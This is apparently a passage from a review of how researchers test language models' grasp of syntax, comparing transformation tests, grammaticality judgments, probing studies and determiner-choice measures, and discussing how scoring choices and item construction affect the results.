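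Most errors on questions did not come from the linear rule, because the models tended to front whichever auxiliary was not negated. This gives the right answer for "The unicorn that hasn't entertained the newts has observed the yak", but it turns "The unicorn that has entertained the newts hasn't observed the yak" into "Has the unicorn that has entertained the newts observed the yak?", which is grammatical but is the question form of a different statement. Like a habit of always fronting *can*, this may produce a score that looks like a mixture of the two rules. Half the verbs in the worked examples were negative, so the prompt did not teach the habit. Mueller and colleagues suspect that it comes from ordinary text, where questions probably begin with *has* more often than with *hasn't*.

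The same models also had to classify whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The lawyer was advised by the actor" does not imply "The lawyer advised the actor", although the words nearly match. GPT-4 was right on 97% of the pairs where the second sentence did follow and 64% of those where it did not. Describing the grammar first made most models worse on the pairs where it did not follow, and code-davinci-002 dropped from 81% to 59%. Training on code gave no clear advantage on this task, so a model's rank on transformations did not carry over to it, even though both depend on syntax.

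These results are now historical, because all ten models date from 2023 or earlier. OpenAI stopped supporting code-davinci-002 during the study.

### Newer scores on questions, passives and tense

The most recent numbers for all three transformations come from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, using a prompt that contained an instruction and a worked example. The model correctly turned 94% of sentences into the passive and scored above 96% on both yes/no questions and the present tense. In one yes/no question item, the subject was "the professor who the painter will encourage" and the main auxiliary was *would*, so the question had to begin with *would*, not *will*.

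McCoy and colleagues were studying the model's internal workings and did not withhold any type of sentence. The scores cover both simple sentences and sentences with relative clauses. Still, the linear rule gives the wrong question for every statement with a relative clause on the subject, so it could reach 96% only if such statements made up no more than 4% of the test. The passive result is harder to interpret in terms of the two rules. The worked example in that prompt contained a relative clause to show the model which clause to change.

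No published study appears to have run these tests on a frontier model released in 2026. Linguists often choose smaller models on purpose. In a lecture on language models, Futrell (2026) used models that run on a laptop rather than commercial systems, though he noted a 2025 finding by Beguš and colleagues that frontier models can draw accurate syntactic trees for some difficult sentences. The closest to a current score is GPT-5.4's near-perfect result on PoSH-Bench's question pairs, which is a judgment test. Since a 20-billion-parameter model already gets nearly all of these questions right, the largest current models very likely do too, but that is an inference. GPT-4's 97% from 2023 is no substitute for testing them, especially since it counts only the first word.

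An older judgment result is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, GPT-4 always rated correct questions above incorrect ones, in both English and Norwegian. But the incorrect question in the English example is "\*Had the boy who is crying will go outside?" The word "had" does not appear in the original sentence, so a model can reject the question without knowing which auxiliary should move.

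### Two transformations in a row

Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, asked whether a model that has learned single transformations can combine them. They defined ten types of transformation, including three kinds of passive, three kinds of raising ("It seems that John is honest" becomes "John seems to be honest") and question formation. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the sentence pairs. The dataset has 19,100 single transformations and 3,881 nested ones, in which the output of one transformation is the input to the next. For example, "The artist applied the makeup for the photoshoot" becomes "The makeup was applied for the photoshoot by the artist" and then "Was the makeup applied for the photoshoot by the artist?"

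They fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. The prompt named the transformation only by a letter, as in "Transform (A)", so the model had to learn from the training pairs what each letter meant. Updating all the weights worked poorly: 54.8% of answers on single transformations were exact matches. The table shows the results for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, here 0.52% of the parameters. An exact match reproduces the correct output word for word, and a partial match has a word overlap of at least 0.8.

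| Task | Exact match | Partial match |
|---|---|---|
| Single transformation | 96.40% | 98.80% |
| Two transformations | 0.00% | 86.95% |
| Two transformations, first result supplied | 82.74% | 84.56% |
| Two transformations in an unseen combination | 0.00% | 45.83% |
| Unseen combination, first result supplied | 4.92% | 9.85% |

The first row shows that the model learned what the letters meant, but it doesn't show which rule the model used to form questions. The dataset's example of question formation, "She can swim", fits both rules.

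Chen and colleagues take the second row to mean that the model had grasped parts of the transformations but couldn't separate them. But a score of exactly zero is suspicious, because the same model got 82.74% when it was given the first result, and the version with all its weights updated got 37.2% without it, despite being much worse at single transformations. The model had to write both the intermediate and the final sentence. If it regularly left one out or formatted them differently from the answer key, it would score zero however good its grammar was.

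The last row is the clearest evidence that the model could not combine what it had learned. Given the result of the first step, the model had only one step left, and it could do single steps almost perfectly. Yet it got fewer than 5% right when the combination was new. It seems to have learned each familiar combination as a separate transformation. The dataset had only about 500 examples of each combination, so more training data might change this.

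### What word overlap cannot see

The partial scores are the only sign of success in the second and fourth rows, and they do not measure syntax. Chen and colleagues calculated word overlap as the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of words that two sentences share by the number of words that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the unordered sets of words in the two sentences. The table compares several answers with the correct question for "My walrus that will eat can giggle".

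| Answer | Overlap with the correct question | Partial match? |
|---|---|---|
| Can my walrus that will eat giggle? | 7/7 = 1 | Yes |
| \*Will my walrus that eat can giggle? | 7/7 = 1 | Yes |
| \*Can my walrus that will eat can giggle? | 7/7 = 1 | Yes |
| Will my walrus that can eat giggle? | 7/7 = 1 | Yes |
| Can my walrus that will eat laugh? | 6/8 = 0.75 | No |

The hierarchical and linear rules produce questions with the same seven words, so both get a perfect score of 1. A question that repeats the auxiliary, an error children often make, also scores 1, as do the question that belongs to a different statement and a copy of the original statement. The only answer that fails has correct syntax but one wrong word.

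The same happens with Chen and colleagues' own example. The passive sentence about the makeup and the question formed from it contain exactly the same words, so a model that stopped at the passive would still get full marks for the question. The metric is stricter when a transformation adds words. A model that copied the original sentence about the artist would narrowly fail, with an overlap of 6/8, because the passive adds *was* and *by*. The 86.95% therefore includes an unknown mix of nearly correct outputs and outputs that may have skipped a step.

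### Words and roles inside GPT-OSS

McCoy and colleagues examined how GPT-OSS represents each word's role when it transforms a sentence. They treat a sentence as a set of pairs, each made up of a word and its role. In "The spy helped the poet," *spy* is the subject, *helped* is the verb and *poet* is the object. A network needs some way to attach words to roles, because if it only added up the vectors (lists of numbers) for these three words, "The poet helped the spy" would produce the same total.

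One solution is a tensor product representation, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, one of the study's authors, introduced in 1987. Every word has a vector f and every role a vector r. Multiplying each number in f by each number in r gives a grid, written f ⊗ r, that stands for the word in that role. Suppose *spy* is (1, 2), *poet* is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). With one row for each number in the word's vector, *spy* as subject gives the rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), and *poet* as object gives (0, 3) and (0, 1). They add up to (1, 3) and (2, 1). If the two nouns trade places, the total is (3, 1) and (1, 2), so the two sentences no longer look alike. A final step converts the sum to the size of the network's own vectors:

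E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Their method, called DISCOVER, tests whether a network's vectors have this form. The researchers decide which roles to look for, then fit f, r, W and b so that E matches the network's vectors as closely as possible. They did this for each of GPT-OSS's 25 layers and replaced the model's vectors for the input sentence with the fitted vectors. If GPT-OSS still writes the correct answer, the fitted vectors must contain the information needed to produce it.

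The imitations worked best when each word's vector contained that word and all earlier ones, each labeled with a syntactic role such as "adjective modifying the object". Their accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own on all three transformations and on three other tasks in arithmetic, logic and code. But on the transformations, roles that recorded only a word's position, counted from both ends, did nearly as well. Replacement alone therefore does not show whether GPT-OSS represents structure or word order.

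### Editing a sentence from the inside

Because the formula is a sum, the researchers can subtract one pair and add another. To make GPT-OSS treat "The spy helped the clever poet" as "The clever spy helped the poet", they subtract *clever* as object adjective and add it as subject adjective in every vector that should contain it. They then check whether the output changes to match, which makes this a causal test. Across 31 kinds of edit, with 100 trials of each, GPT-OSS produced the intended output 90.3% of the time on average. In the present-tense task, moving an adjective from object to subject worked 98% of the time, and moving a whole relative clause worked 95.8% of the time, even though one of the verbs had to change from singular to plural.

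These edits could still be working on word positions, so McCoy and colleagues designed a control. They moved *popular* to *librarian* in two sentences, "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". Both edits move the adjective from the fifth word to the eighth, but in the first sentence it goes from the phrase attached to the subject to the object, and in the second from the object to the phrase attached to it. If GPT-OSS used only positions, the edit made for one sentence should work equally well on the other. The table gives the success rates for matched and swapped edits, with one figure for each sentence.

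| Task | Phrase in the sentence | Direction of the adjective | Matched edits | Swapped edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Prepositional phrase | Later | 100%, 94% | 0%, 0% |
| Passive | Prepositional phrase | Earlier | 100%, 94% | 3%, 0% |
| Passive | Relative clause | Later | 100%, 99% | 0%, 3% |
| Passive | Relative clause | Earlier | 100%, 100% | 53%, 7% |
| Present tense | Prepositional phrase | Later | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
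| Present tense | Prepositional phrase | Earlier | 100%, 100% | 3%, 7% |
| Present tense | Relative clause | Later | 98%, 100% | 4%, 38% |
| Present tense | Relative clause | Earlier | 98%, 100% | 39%, 61% |

With prepositional phrases, the swapped edits almost never worked, so GPT-OSS was using more than positions. With relative clauses, they worked up to 61% of the time. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the edits depend on sentence structure, because the matched edits always did much better. The success of swapped edits with relative clauses also suggests that the model represents these clauses partly by position, or that the roles for the two places are similar. Relative clauses distinguish the hierarchical rule from the linear one.

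The control moved adjectives rather than auxiliaries and did not cover question formation. It therefore shows that GPT-OSS attaches words to places in a structure, but not that the model uses this structure to choose which auxiliary to move to the front. The researchers also chose the roles. An imitation can succeed even if it contains more information than the network uses, so a good fit with syntactic roles does not prove that the network distinguishes all of them.

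The same study found a different result for the full stop. McCoy and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct a sentence from the vector for the full stop after it, in GPT-OSS and six other models. For sentences of varied structure, position roles approximated these vectors much better than syntactic roles did, even when the decoder had to produce the sentence's parse tree. So the same model can store word order in one place and grammatical roles in another.

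### Parse trees that do not predict judgment scores

Simple classifiers could find the main auxiliary in the encodings of small recurrent networks that still fronted the wrong one. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar gap between internal structure and judgment scores in 32 pretrained models with up to eight billion parameters. They trained small models, called probes, to recover a sentence's dependency tree from a network's hidden states. The tree links each word to the word it depends on. A probe that finds four of a sentence's six links scores 67%.

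The models whose trees are easiest to recover did not do best on BLiMP, as they should have if models judge sentences by means of these trees. Across the 32 models, the most successful of the three types of probe accounted for about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy, and even that could be chance. Among the 13 groups of phenomena, only agreement between reflexives and their antecedents (*herself* with *Cordelia*) showed a significant link, with two of the three probes. Agarwal and colleagues distrust that link too, because the score of a control probe predicted accuracy on a BLiMP test of irregular word forms. They had trained that probe to recover similarities between word meanings, which should have nothing to do with syntax.

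Agarwal and colleagues then examined single sentences from four of the hardest BLiMP sets and checked whether the probe found the one link that mattered, such as the link between the subject and its verb. The probe finding the link and the model getting the pair right both succeeded or both failed in only 40% to 60% of cases, about as often as if they were unrelated. For example, if the probe found the link in 70% of sentences and the model independently got 60% of the pairs right, they would agree in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of cases.

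The paper concludes that probing a model cannot replace testing its behavior. The result does not show that models judge sentences without using structure, because the probe may recover a tree that the model stores but does not use, or miss structure that it stores in another form. BLiMP may also partly explain the result, since surface cues are enough to solve some of its sets, and on those sets a model that represents trees very well would have no advantage over one that relies on good cues.

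### Shared units for agreement

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets of judgment items, they found the 1% of a model's units (single numbers in its hidden states) whose activity differed most between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. When they split a set in half and repeated the search on each half, the two lists of units shared 63% to 95% of their members, compared with about 1% for random lists.

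Switching these units off reduced accuracy on new pairs from the same set by 7.61 percentage points on average, against 1.68 points for randomly chosen units. Most of that average comes from Gemma, which lost 20.91 points, and Mistral, which lost 12.72. The other five models lost about 4 points on average, including DeepSeek, which lost only 0.76. So in most models these units matter for the judgments but are largely dispensable.

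The models also used some of the same units for agreement between subject and verb, between determiner and noun (*that chair*), and between a reflexive and its antecedent. The lists of units for different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their members on average, whereas an agreement list shared 6% to 8% with lists for other phenomena. The pattern also held in Russian and Chinese. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real category for these models. By contrast, BLiMP's sets on quantifiers shared few units with one another.

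### Telling a rule from a shortcut

A model could use shared units whether it follows a rule or a shortcut. A model that matched each verb to the leftmost noun would still need to represent singular and plural, and could use the same units to do so in every kind of agreement. Units that respond to a mismatch in number show that the model detects the mismatch, but not how it selects the noun to compare with the verb. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that each type of transformation changes a small model's hidden states in its own way, but the added words alone could cause these differences. Passives add *was* and *by*, and raising adds *to be*.

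Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025), in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, compared how models handle ordinary grammars and grammars based on word position. They gave six models ten labeled sentences in a prompt and asked whether a new sentence followed the same grammar. The ordinary grammars were those of English, Italian and Japanese. In one of the position-based grammars, *doesn't* must be the fifth word, so "a woman reads a doesn't chapter" counts as correct. The neurons that mattered most for the ordinary grammars overlapped heavily with one another and much less with those for the position-based grammars. Switching off either group of neurons hurt judgments about its own kind of grammar more than judgments about the other kind. The neurons for ordinary grammars also mattered for sentences made of invented words,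 so familiar vocabulary does not explain the result.

However, every incorrect sentence for the ordinary grammars was made by swapping the last two words, as in "\*a woman reads chapter a". In English, a model can reject such a sentence because it ends in an article, without knowing anything about phrases. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues therefore show that models process normal and abnormal word order with partly different neurons. It is still unclear whether the neurons for normal order apply structural rules or recognize familiar sequences.

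The swapped edits in GPT-OSS avoid this weakness because they vary only the structure and hold word positions constant. For questions, a researcher could take "My walrus that will eat can giggle", leave every word in place, and edit the model's vectors to represent *can* as part of the relative clause and *will* as part of the main clause. A model that follows the hierarchical rule should then begin its question with *will* instead of *can*. Fronting the last auxiliary also gives the right question for the original statement, but a model that uses this rule should still begin with *can* after the edit.

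## Whether producing a sentence is a stricter test than judging one

Mueller, Frank and colleagues chose transformation over classification because they thought cues from neighboring words could inflate a classifier's score. The view that a model needs more grammar to write the correct question than to pick it out rests on four premises:

1. Guessing earns less when a model has to write a sentence than when it has to choose one.
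2. The hierarchical rule relates a question to a statement, and a judgment on the question alone never tests that relation.
3. A model that writes a sentence has to settle every word, so one telling word pair is not enough.
4. The mistakes in a written answer show which rule the model followed.

Each premise is true of some transformation tests and false of others, depending on how researchers choose the items and score the answers.

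### What guessing earns

A model that guesses between two sentences is right half the time, and one that guesses among six is right a sixth of the time. The chance of producing a whole sentence correctly by guessing depends on what the model has learned. If a model drew each word at random from the 66 in McCoy and colleagues' artificial language, it would write the seven-word question "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?" about once in 5.5 trillion attempts. If it had learned to reuse the words of the statement but not how to order them, it would write the question about once in 7! = 5,040 attempts.

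If a network has also learned to copy the statement in order, and its only possible mistakes are in which auxiliary it fronts and which it deletes, it can produce just six questions. Yedetore and colleagues offered their networks the same six in the judgment test, so a network that guesses has a one in six chance of being right whether it writes the question or chooses it.

Scoring only the first word raises the chance of a correct guess again. Yedetore and colleagues put chance at one divided by the size of the vocabulary, which is nearly zero. That is right for a network that has learned nothing, but a network that has learned to begin with an auxiliary from the statement will guess correctly half the time, as in a minimal pair.

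The formula for guessing on BLiMP's pairs extends to any format. If a guess has a chance g of being right, a model that knows a share q of the items scores s = q + (1 − q)g, so

q = (s − g)/(1 − g)

The table applies this to a score of 60% in each format.

| Format | Chance of guessing right | Share known at a score of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two sentences | 1/2 | 20% |
| First word, from the statement's two auxiliaries | 1/2 | 20% |
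| First word, from four auxiliaries | 1/4 | 47% |
| Labeling both sentences of a pair correctly | 1/4 | 47% |
| Choice among six sentences | 1/6 | 52% |
| Whole question, right words in unknown order | 1/5,040 | 60% |

A first-word accuracy of 60% is therefore weaker evidence than 60% on a six-way choice, even though the model wrote the word itself.

The 1/2 chance of guessing correctly on a pair also assumes that the model has no preference for one position, but when a prompt labels two sentences A and B, a model may favor A whatever the sentences are. To correct for this, *Explain-then-Process* averages three trials, with the grammatical sentence as A, then as B, then in random order. A model that always answered A would score 100%, 0% and about 50%, for an average of about 50%.

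### The relation between statement and question

Yedetore and colleagues would like an experiment to train a model on a realistic task and score it on how two sentences correspond, but they know of none that fully does both. Predicting the next word is fairly realistic but doesn't involve pairs of sentences, while turning statements into questions involves pairs but is artificial.

A judgment test can include the relation between a statement and its question. The model could see "My walrus that will eat can giggle" and choose between "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?" and "Will my walrus that can eat giggle?", which is the question form of a different statement. However, a model could choose correctly by picking the question that shares the longer string with the statement, because only the correct question keeps *my walrus that will eat* intact.

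Some production tests do not involve a relation between sentences. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2026), in *Child-directed speech facilitates production, not comprehension, in BabyLMs*, trained small models on 10 million words each and had them complete 100 sentence openings, such as "I like to play with my". Half of the openings came from children's speech and half from educational web pages. Another language model judged whether each completed sentence was acceptable.

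| Training text | Acceptable completions, children's openings | Acceptable completions, web openings | BLiMP | MultiBLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to children | 92.8% | 44.1% | 63.7% | 58.6% |
| Educational web pages | 44.1% | 21.1% | 68.0% | 91.0% |

Whether writing sentences was easier or harder than judging them depended on the model. The model trained on speech to children wrote about twice as many acceptable sentences as the other model, but it did slightly worse on BLiMP and much worse on MultiBLiMP's agreement pairs. A model that picks its own ending can keep it simple. After a tenth of its training, the first model completed the opening above with "toys", while the second wrote "be a few of the world".

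There is also a theoretical reason to expect free writing to be easy. Hu and colleagues note that large models almost always write grammatical sentences, although their probabilities are poor at separating grammatical single sentences from ungrammatical ones. This is partly because unpaired sentences express different messages. Hu and colleagues also cite a result by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan about a learner that sees examples from one of a countable list of possible languages. The learner can always learn to produce new valid strings, but for most lists it cannot identify the language.

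Producing a valid example can require less knowledge than judging one. Suppose a learner has seen 4, 8 and 16, and the language is either the even numbers or the multiples of four. The learner can safely write 20, which belongs to both, but can't judge 6 without knowing which language is the right one.

A transformation test prevents this caution because the statement determines which sentence the model has to write. The model cannot avoid a relative clause by producing a question about something simpler.

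### Whole sentences and their errors

In Kam and colleagues' test, the pair *who is* decided most of the choices because only the grammatical question contained it. The same cue helps a model that writes its own question, even though that model has no bad alternative to reject. After "Is the boy who", a model that has learned only that *is* often follows *who* will write *is*, which avoids the error "\*who crying" that the linear rule produces. Fitz's learner ordered words using only such statistics, and about nine in ten of its complex questions were correct.

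Producing a whole sentence adds more places where a cue can stop working, and a strict score is needed to detect these failures. In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, the GRUs with attention put the main auxiliary at the front in 48% of their questions but got only 3% of the questions entirely right. First-word accuracy hides that difference, as does word overlap, which gives full marks to the question formed by the linear rule.

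The best argument for testing production is that it can reveal errors a choice test leaves out. In their six-way choice test, Yedetore and colleagues excluded questions that begin with an auxiliary missing from the statement, because they had no obvious way to decide which auxiliary to use. When networks of the same kinds wrote their own questions, they often began with a word that was neither of the statement's auxiliaries, an error the choice test could not have revealed. Yedetore and colleagues note more generally that free writing allows for rules the researchers did not think of.

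However, errors do not always show which rule was used. The doubled *is* in children's questions could come from fronting either auxiliary, and McCoy and colleagues could classify only 65% of the GRUs' questions. A test that offers several candidate sentences also distinguishes types of error, as the six-way test did, but only the types its candidates include.

### Producing as ranking

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to the possible next words at each step and picking a likely one. Writing a question and preferring it to an alternative therefore use the same probabilities, and the two tests differ mainly in the number of alternatives. A minimal pair has one alternative, the six-way test has five, and in production every other possible string is an alternative.

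Producing a sentence is most clearly the stricter test when a model's answer is the most probable string after the statement it is asked to transform. A correct answer must then be more probable than every alternative, including the incorrect sentence in any minimal pair. A model that produces the correct sentence would therefore also choose it over the incorrect one, but a model that chooses correctly could still produce some other incorrect sentence.

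The guarantee has two conditions. The model's input must include the statement in both tests, but judgment tests usually leave it out. The model must also write the most probable sentence, which it may miss if it writes one word at a time. Suppose that after the walrus statement a model gives *can* a probability of 0.55 as the first word and *will* 0.45. The rest of the correct question has a probability of 0.5 after *can*, and the rest of the linear rule's question has 0.9 after *will*. The full questions then have probabilities of 0.275 and 0.405, so the model could write the correct question and still give the wrong one a higher probability when the two are compared. DuSell and Cotterell's plain transformer had a similar mismatch. It gave the main auxiliary a higher probability as the first word, but the linear rule's question was much more probable as a whole.

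Masked language models can rank sentences but are poorly suited to writing them, so a production test is hard to give them. Yet among models trained on little text, they score highest on BLiMP, which tests judgment. ELC-BERT, a variant of BERT, scores 80% after training on 10 million words, higher than GPT-2 does after 100 million. Bazin and colleagues question the use of masked models to study how children learn language, because they think a model of human language should be able to generate sentences.

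### Shortcuts in transformation tests

A model that has to write the question can still use the shortcut of fronting the last auxiliary. Yedetore and colleagues concede that this rule would pass their six-way test, but say it doesn't matter in their case because their models failed. A model may also prefer a particular auxiliary. The table shows the first-word accuracy of four rules when every statement contains *can* and one other auxiliary, and *can* is in the main clause in half of them.

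| Rule | Relative clause on the subject | Relative clause on the object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front the first auxiliary | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Front the last auxiliary | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always front *can* | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Front the main auxiliary | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the test includes both types of statement, no shortcut scores above 50% overall, but the average does not distinguish the three shortcuts. Researchers can distinguish them by reporting separate scores for each type of statement and results for each auxiliary. A judgment test with both types of item would detect the same shortcuts, so production has no advantage here.

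### Copying errors and misread tasks

Full-sentence scoring penalizes mistakes that have nothing to do with the hierarchical rule. If the statement is "the child did learn" and the model writes "did the baby learn", it gets no credit even though it formed the question correctly. Yedetore and colleagues suspect that their transformers wrote more ordinary questions in full than their LSTMs did because transformers can look back at each word of the statement, while LSTMs have to compress it into a fixed-length list of numbers. If so, the 19-point gap between them reflects how well each model retains the words of the statement.

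Children's tests have the same problem. Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026), in *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, cite the Wug test, in which an experimenter shows a child an invented creature called a wug, then two of them, and waits for the child to say *wugs*. Children have learned the plural rule by the age of two but don't answer reliably until about first grade, because using a new word on request is hard in itself. Hu and colleagues compare such mismatches to measuring a squirrel's intelligence with a Rubik's cube.

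A language model may also misinterpret the request. Mueller, Webson and colleagues got the answers "True" and "No" from some models, which is evidence about how those models process prompts.

Yedetore and colleagues regard a high score on their tests as necessary but not sufficient for human-like learning. A failure is therefore more informative than a success, but only if missing grammar is the likely cause. Missing grammar is more likely to explain a low first-word score than a low full-sentence score, although guessing also produces higher first-word scores. Sorting the errors by type is more useful than choosing between the two scores. It showed, for instance, that the GRUs' most common failures involved auxiliaries, not copying.

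### Training on the task

Most of the networks in the transformation studies learned the task from 100,000 examples or more, so their scores may reflect that training rather than what they knew before it. This is a problem when testing a pretrained model, as it is with a classifier trained on CoLA, but not when testing a network trained from scratch, where the question is what it will learn from given data.

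In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) trained small GPT-2-style models on up to 10 million words of speech to children, then rewarded them for sentences likely to get certain responses from a caregiver. One reward favored sentences whose pattern a caregiver would reuse, as when "Mommy eats too" follows "I eat". It raised the chance that a freely written sentence was grammatical by about 8 percentage points in models trained on one million words, and by 6 in models trained on 10 million. It did not reliably improve accuracy on BLiMP and Zorro, which test grammaticality judgments.

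Either the models had learned to write a safer kind of sentence, or they had learned grammar that the BLiMP and Zorro benchmarks do not cover. Liu and colleagues think it is too early to decide. The benchmarks overlap only partly with the mistakes children make when they speak. But a reward that directly penalized grammatical errors improved both measures, so the benchmarks can detect at least some learning from rewards.

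A withheld-case design partly answers the objection, because its training questions cannot directly teach a model which auxiliary to move when the rules disagree. But the other training sentences still influence the model's choice, as Qin and colleagues found with copied statements.

### Judgments in linguistics

Linguists built much of their theory of syntax, including the hierarchical rule, on evidence from grammaticality judgments. If judgments were worthless as evidence, researchers would have no correct answers to score a transformation test against.

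But linguists assume that speakers have rules and use judgments to find out which ones, while model testers use them to find out whether a model has any. A linguist who suspects a rival explanation can also invent another sentence to rule it out, whereas a benchmark has a fixed set of items, and the rival explanation may fit all of them.

Vázquez Martínez and Yang point out that young children cannot judge sentences reliably, so researchers mainly study what children say. As a result, there are no children's judgments to compare with child-scale models' scores on benchmarks like BLiMP.

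### Format and item construction

How strict a test is depends on its format, meaning whether the model chooses a sentence or produces one, and on whether a shortcut gives the right answer on the items. Studies often change both at once. The table crosses the two factors, with the same kind of learner within each row.

| | The shortcut works | The shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|
| The model chooses | Bigram model on Kam and colleagues' question pairs: 87% | The same model once relative pronouns have their own label: 41%, with ties settled by a coin toss |
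| The model produces | McCoy and colleagues' LSTM with attention, full sentences of familiar types: 99.8% | The same kind of network, full questions of the withheld type: 13.3% |

Within each row, the score falls sharply when the shortcut stops working. The drop is nearly twice as large for producing (87 points) as for choosing (46 points), mostly because guessing compresses the scale of a two-way choice. Correcting for guessing with the formula for q gives the bigram model scores of 74% and −18%, where a negative value means that the items misled it. Its drop is then 92 points, about the same as the LSTM's.

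The columns do not measure the effect of format, because a bigram model and an LSTM are very different learners. Yedetore and colleagues come closer, since they used the same kinds of network and the same speech in both formats. Their transformers wrote 87% of ordinary questions in full but chose the correct question in only 6% of the six-way items, where the rules give different answers. Writing was much easier than choosing when the written questions allowed a shortcut. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* comes closest to changing only the format. It reports a gap of roughly 25 points between choosing a present-tense verb and rewriting a past-tense sentence, but the training sentences also differed, so format may not explain the whole gap.

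In these studies, the choice of items changed scores by about 90 points after correcting for guessing, and the format changed them by perhaps 25. How researchers score a written answer can matter more than the format, as the GRUs' first-word and whole-question scores show.

A judgment test can be strict if its items are strict. On the question pairs in PoSH-Bench, Yang and colleagues found that 5-gram models scored between 47% and 61% whatever their training text, so neighboring words help little. GPT-5.4 scored nearly perfectly on the same pairs, so they are not unfairly hard.

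### Determiners in children's conversations

Vázquez Martínez and Yang propose testing a model on the choice between the determiners *the* and *a*, rather than having it judge grammaticality or write sentences. English-speaking children use these words almost without error from the start. The researchers used recorded conversations between 12 children aged two to three and their mothers. Wherever a child said *the* or *a* before a singular noun, they removed the word and recorded the probabilities a model gave to the two words, with the preceding conversation as context. Both words are usually grammatical, so the model cannot succeed by detecting ungrammatical sentences and has to take account of what the speakers have already mentioned.

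They tested 45 models, mostly from the BabyLM competition, and compared each model's overall pattern of choices with human speech in two ways.

The first measure is overlap, the share of nouns that occur with both determiners. A child who had only memorized phrases such as *the bathroom* and *a bath* would have little overlap. Charles Yang had earlier worked out how much to expect from a speaker who combines determiners and nouns freely, given that a few nouns are very common and that most nouns favor one determiner. The children's overlap was 25.1%, against an expected 24.2%. For a model, the chance that a noun would appear with both determiners is

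1 − (p₁ × … × pₖ) − ((1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₖ))

where the noun occurs in k places and pᵢ is the probability of *the* at place i. If a noun occurs three times and the model gives *the* probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the result is 1 − 0.36 − 0.01, or 0.63.

The other measure is how often a speaker changes the determiner when replying about the same noun, as when a mother asked "Have you ever had an itch?" and her child answered "That's the itch over there". Adults talking to one another changed the determiner 21.5% of the time, and the children 22.6%. A model passes either test if its figure does not differ significantly from the benchmark.

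| Model | Training text | Likeliest word matches the child's | Changes of determiner | Overlap test | Change test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTG-BERT | 100 million words | 86.6% | 22.5% | Pass | Pass |
| RoBERTa-base | 30 billion words | 85.3% | 23.9% | Pass | Pass |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million words | 89.8% | 24.7% | Pass | Fail |
| LTG-BERT | 10 million words | 64.0% | 43.3% | Pass | Fail |
| BabyBERTa | 5 million words | 58.0% | 49.7% | Pass | Fail |

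Thirty models passed the overlap test, but four of them, including BabyBERTa, passed only because they nearly always gave the same determiner, which is enough to match the children 58% of the time. Only the first two models in the table passed both tests, and both were trained on far more text than a two-year-old hears. The GPT-BERT model matched the children's words more often than any other but failed the change test. Vázquez Martínez and Yang conclude that accuracy on a forced choice does not rigorously demonstrate adult-like knowledge.

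GPT-BERT's failure is not clear-cut. Its 24.7% is close to the 23.9% that passed, and with 12 children, a pass means only that the data did not show a difference. The measure also depends on how confident a model is. If a model always gave 90% probability to the word the child used, its most likely word would match every time, but its rate of change would be 0.9 × 22.6% + 0.1 × 77.4%, or about 28%, and it would fail.

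A model could also pass for the wrong reason, because the measure records how often the determiner changes but not in which replies. A model that changed the determiner at random 21.5% of the time, regardless of the conversation, would match the adults exactly. Scoring agreement with the child separately for replies that change the determiner and replies that keep it would detect such a model.
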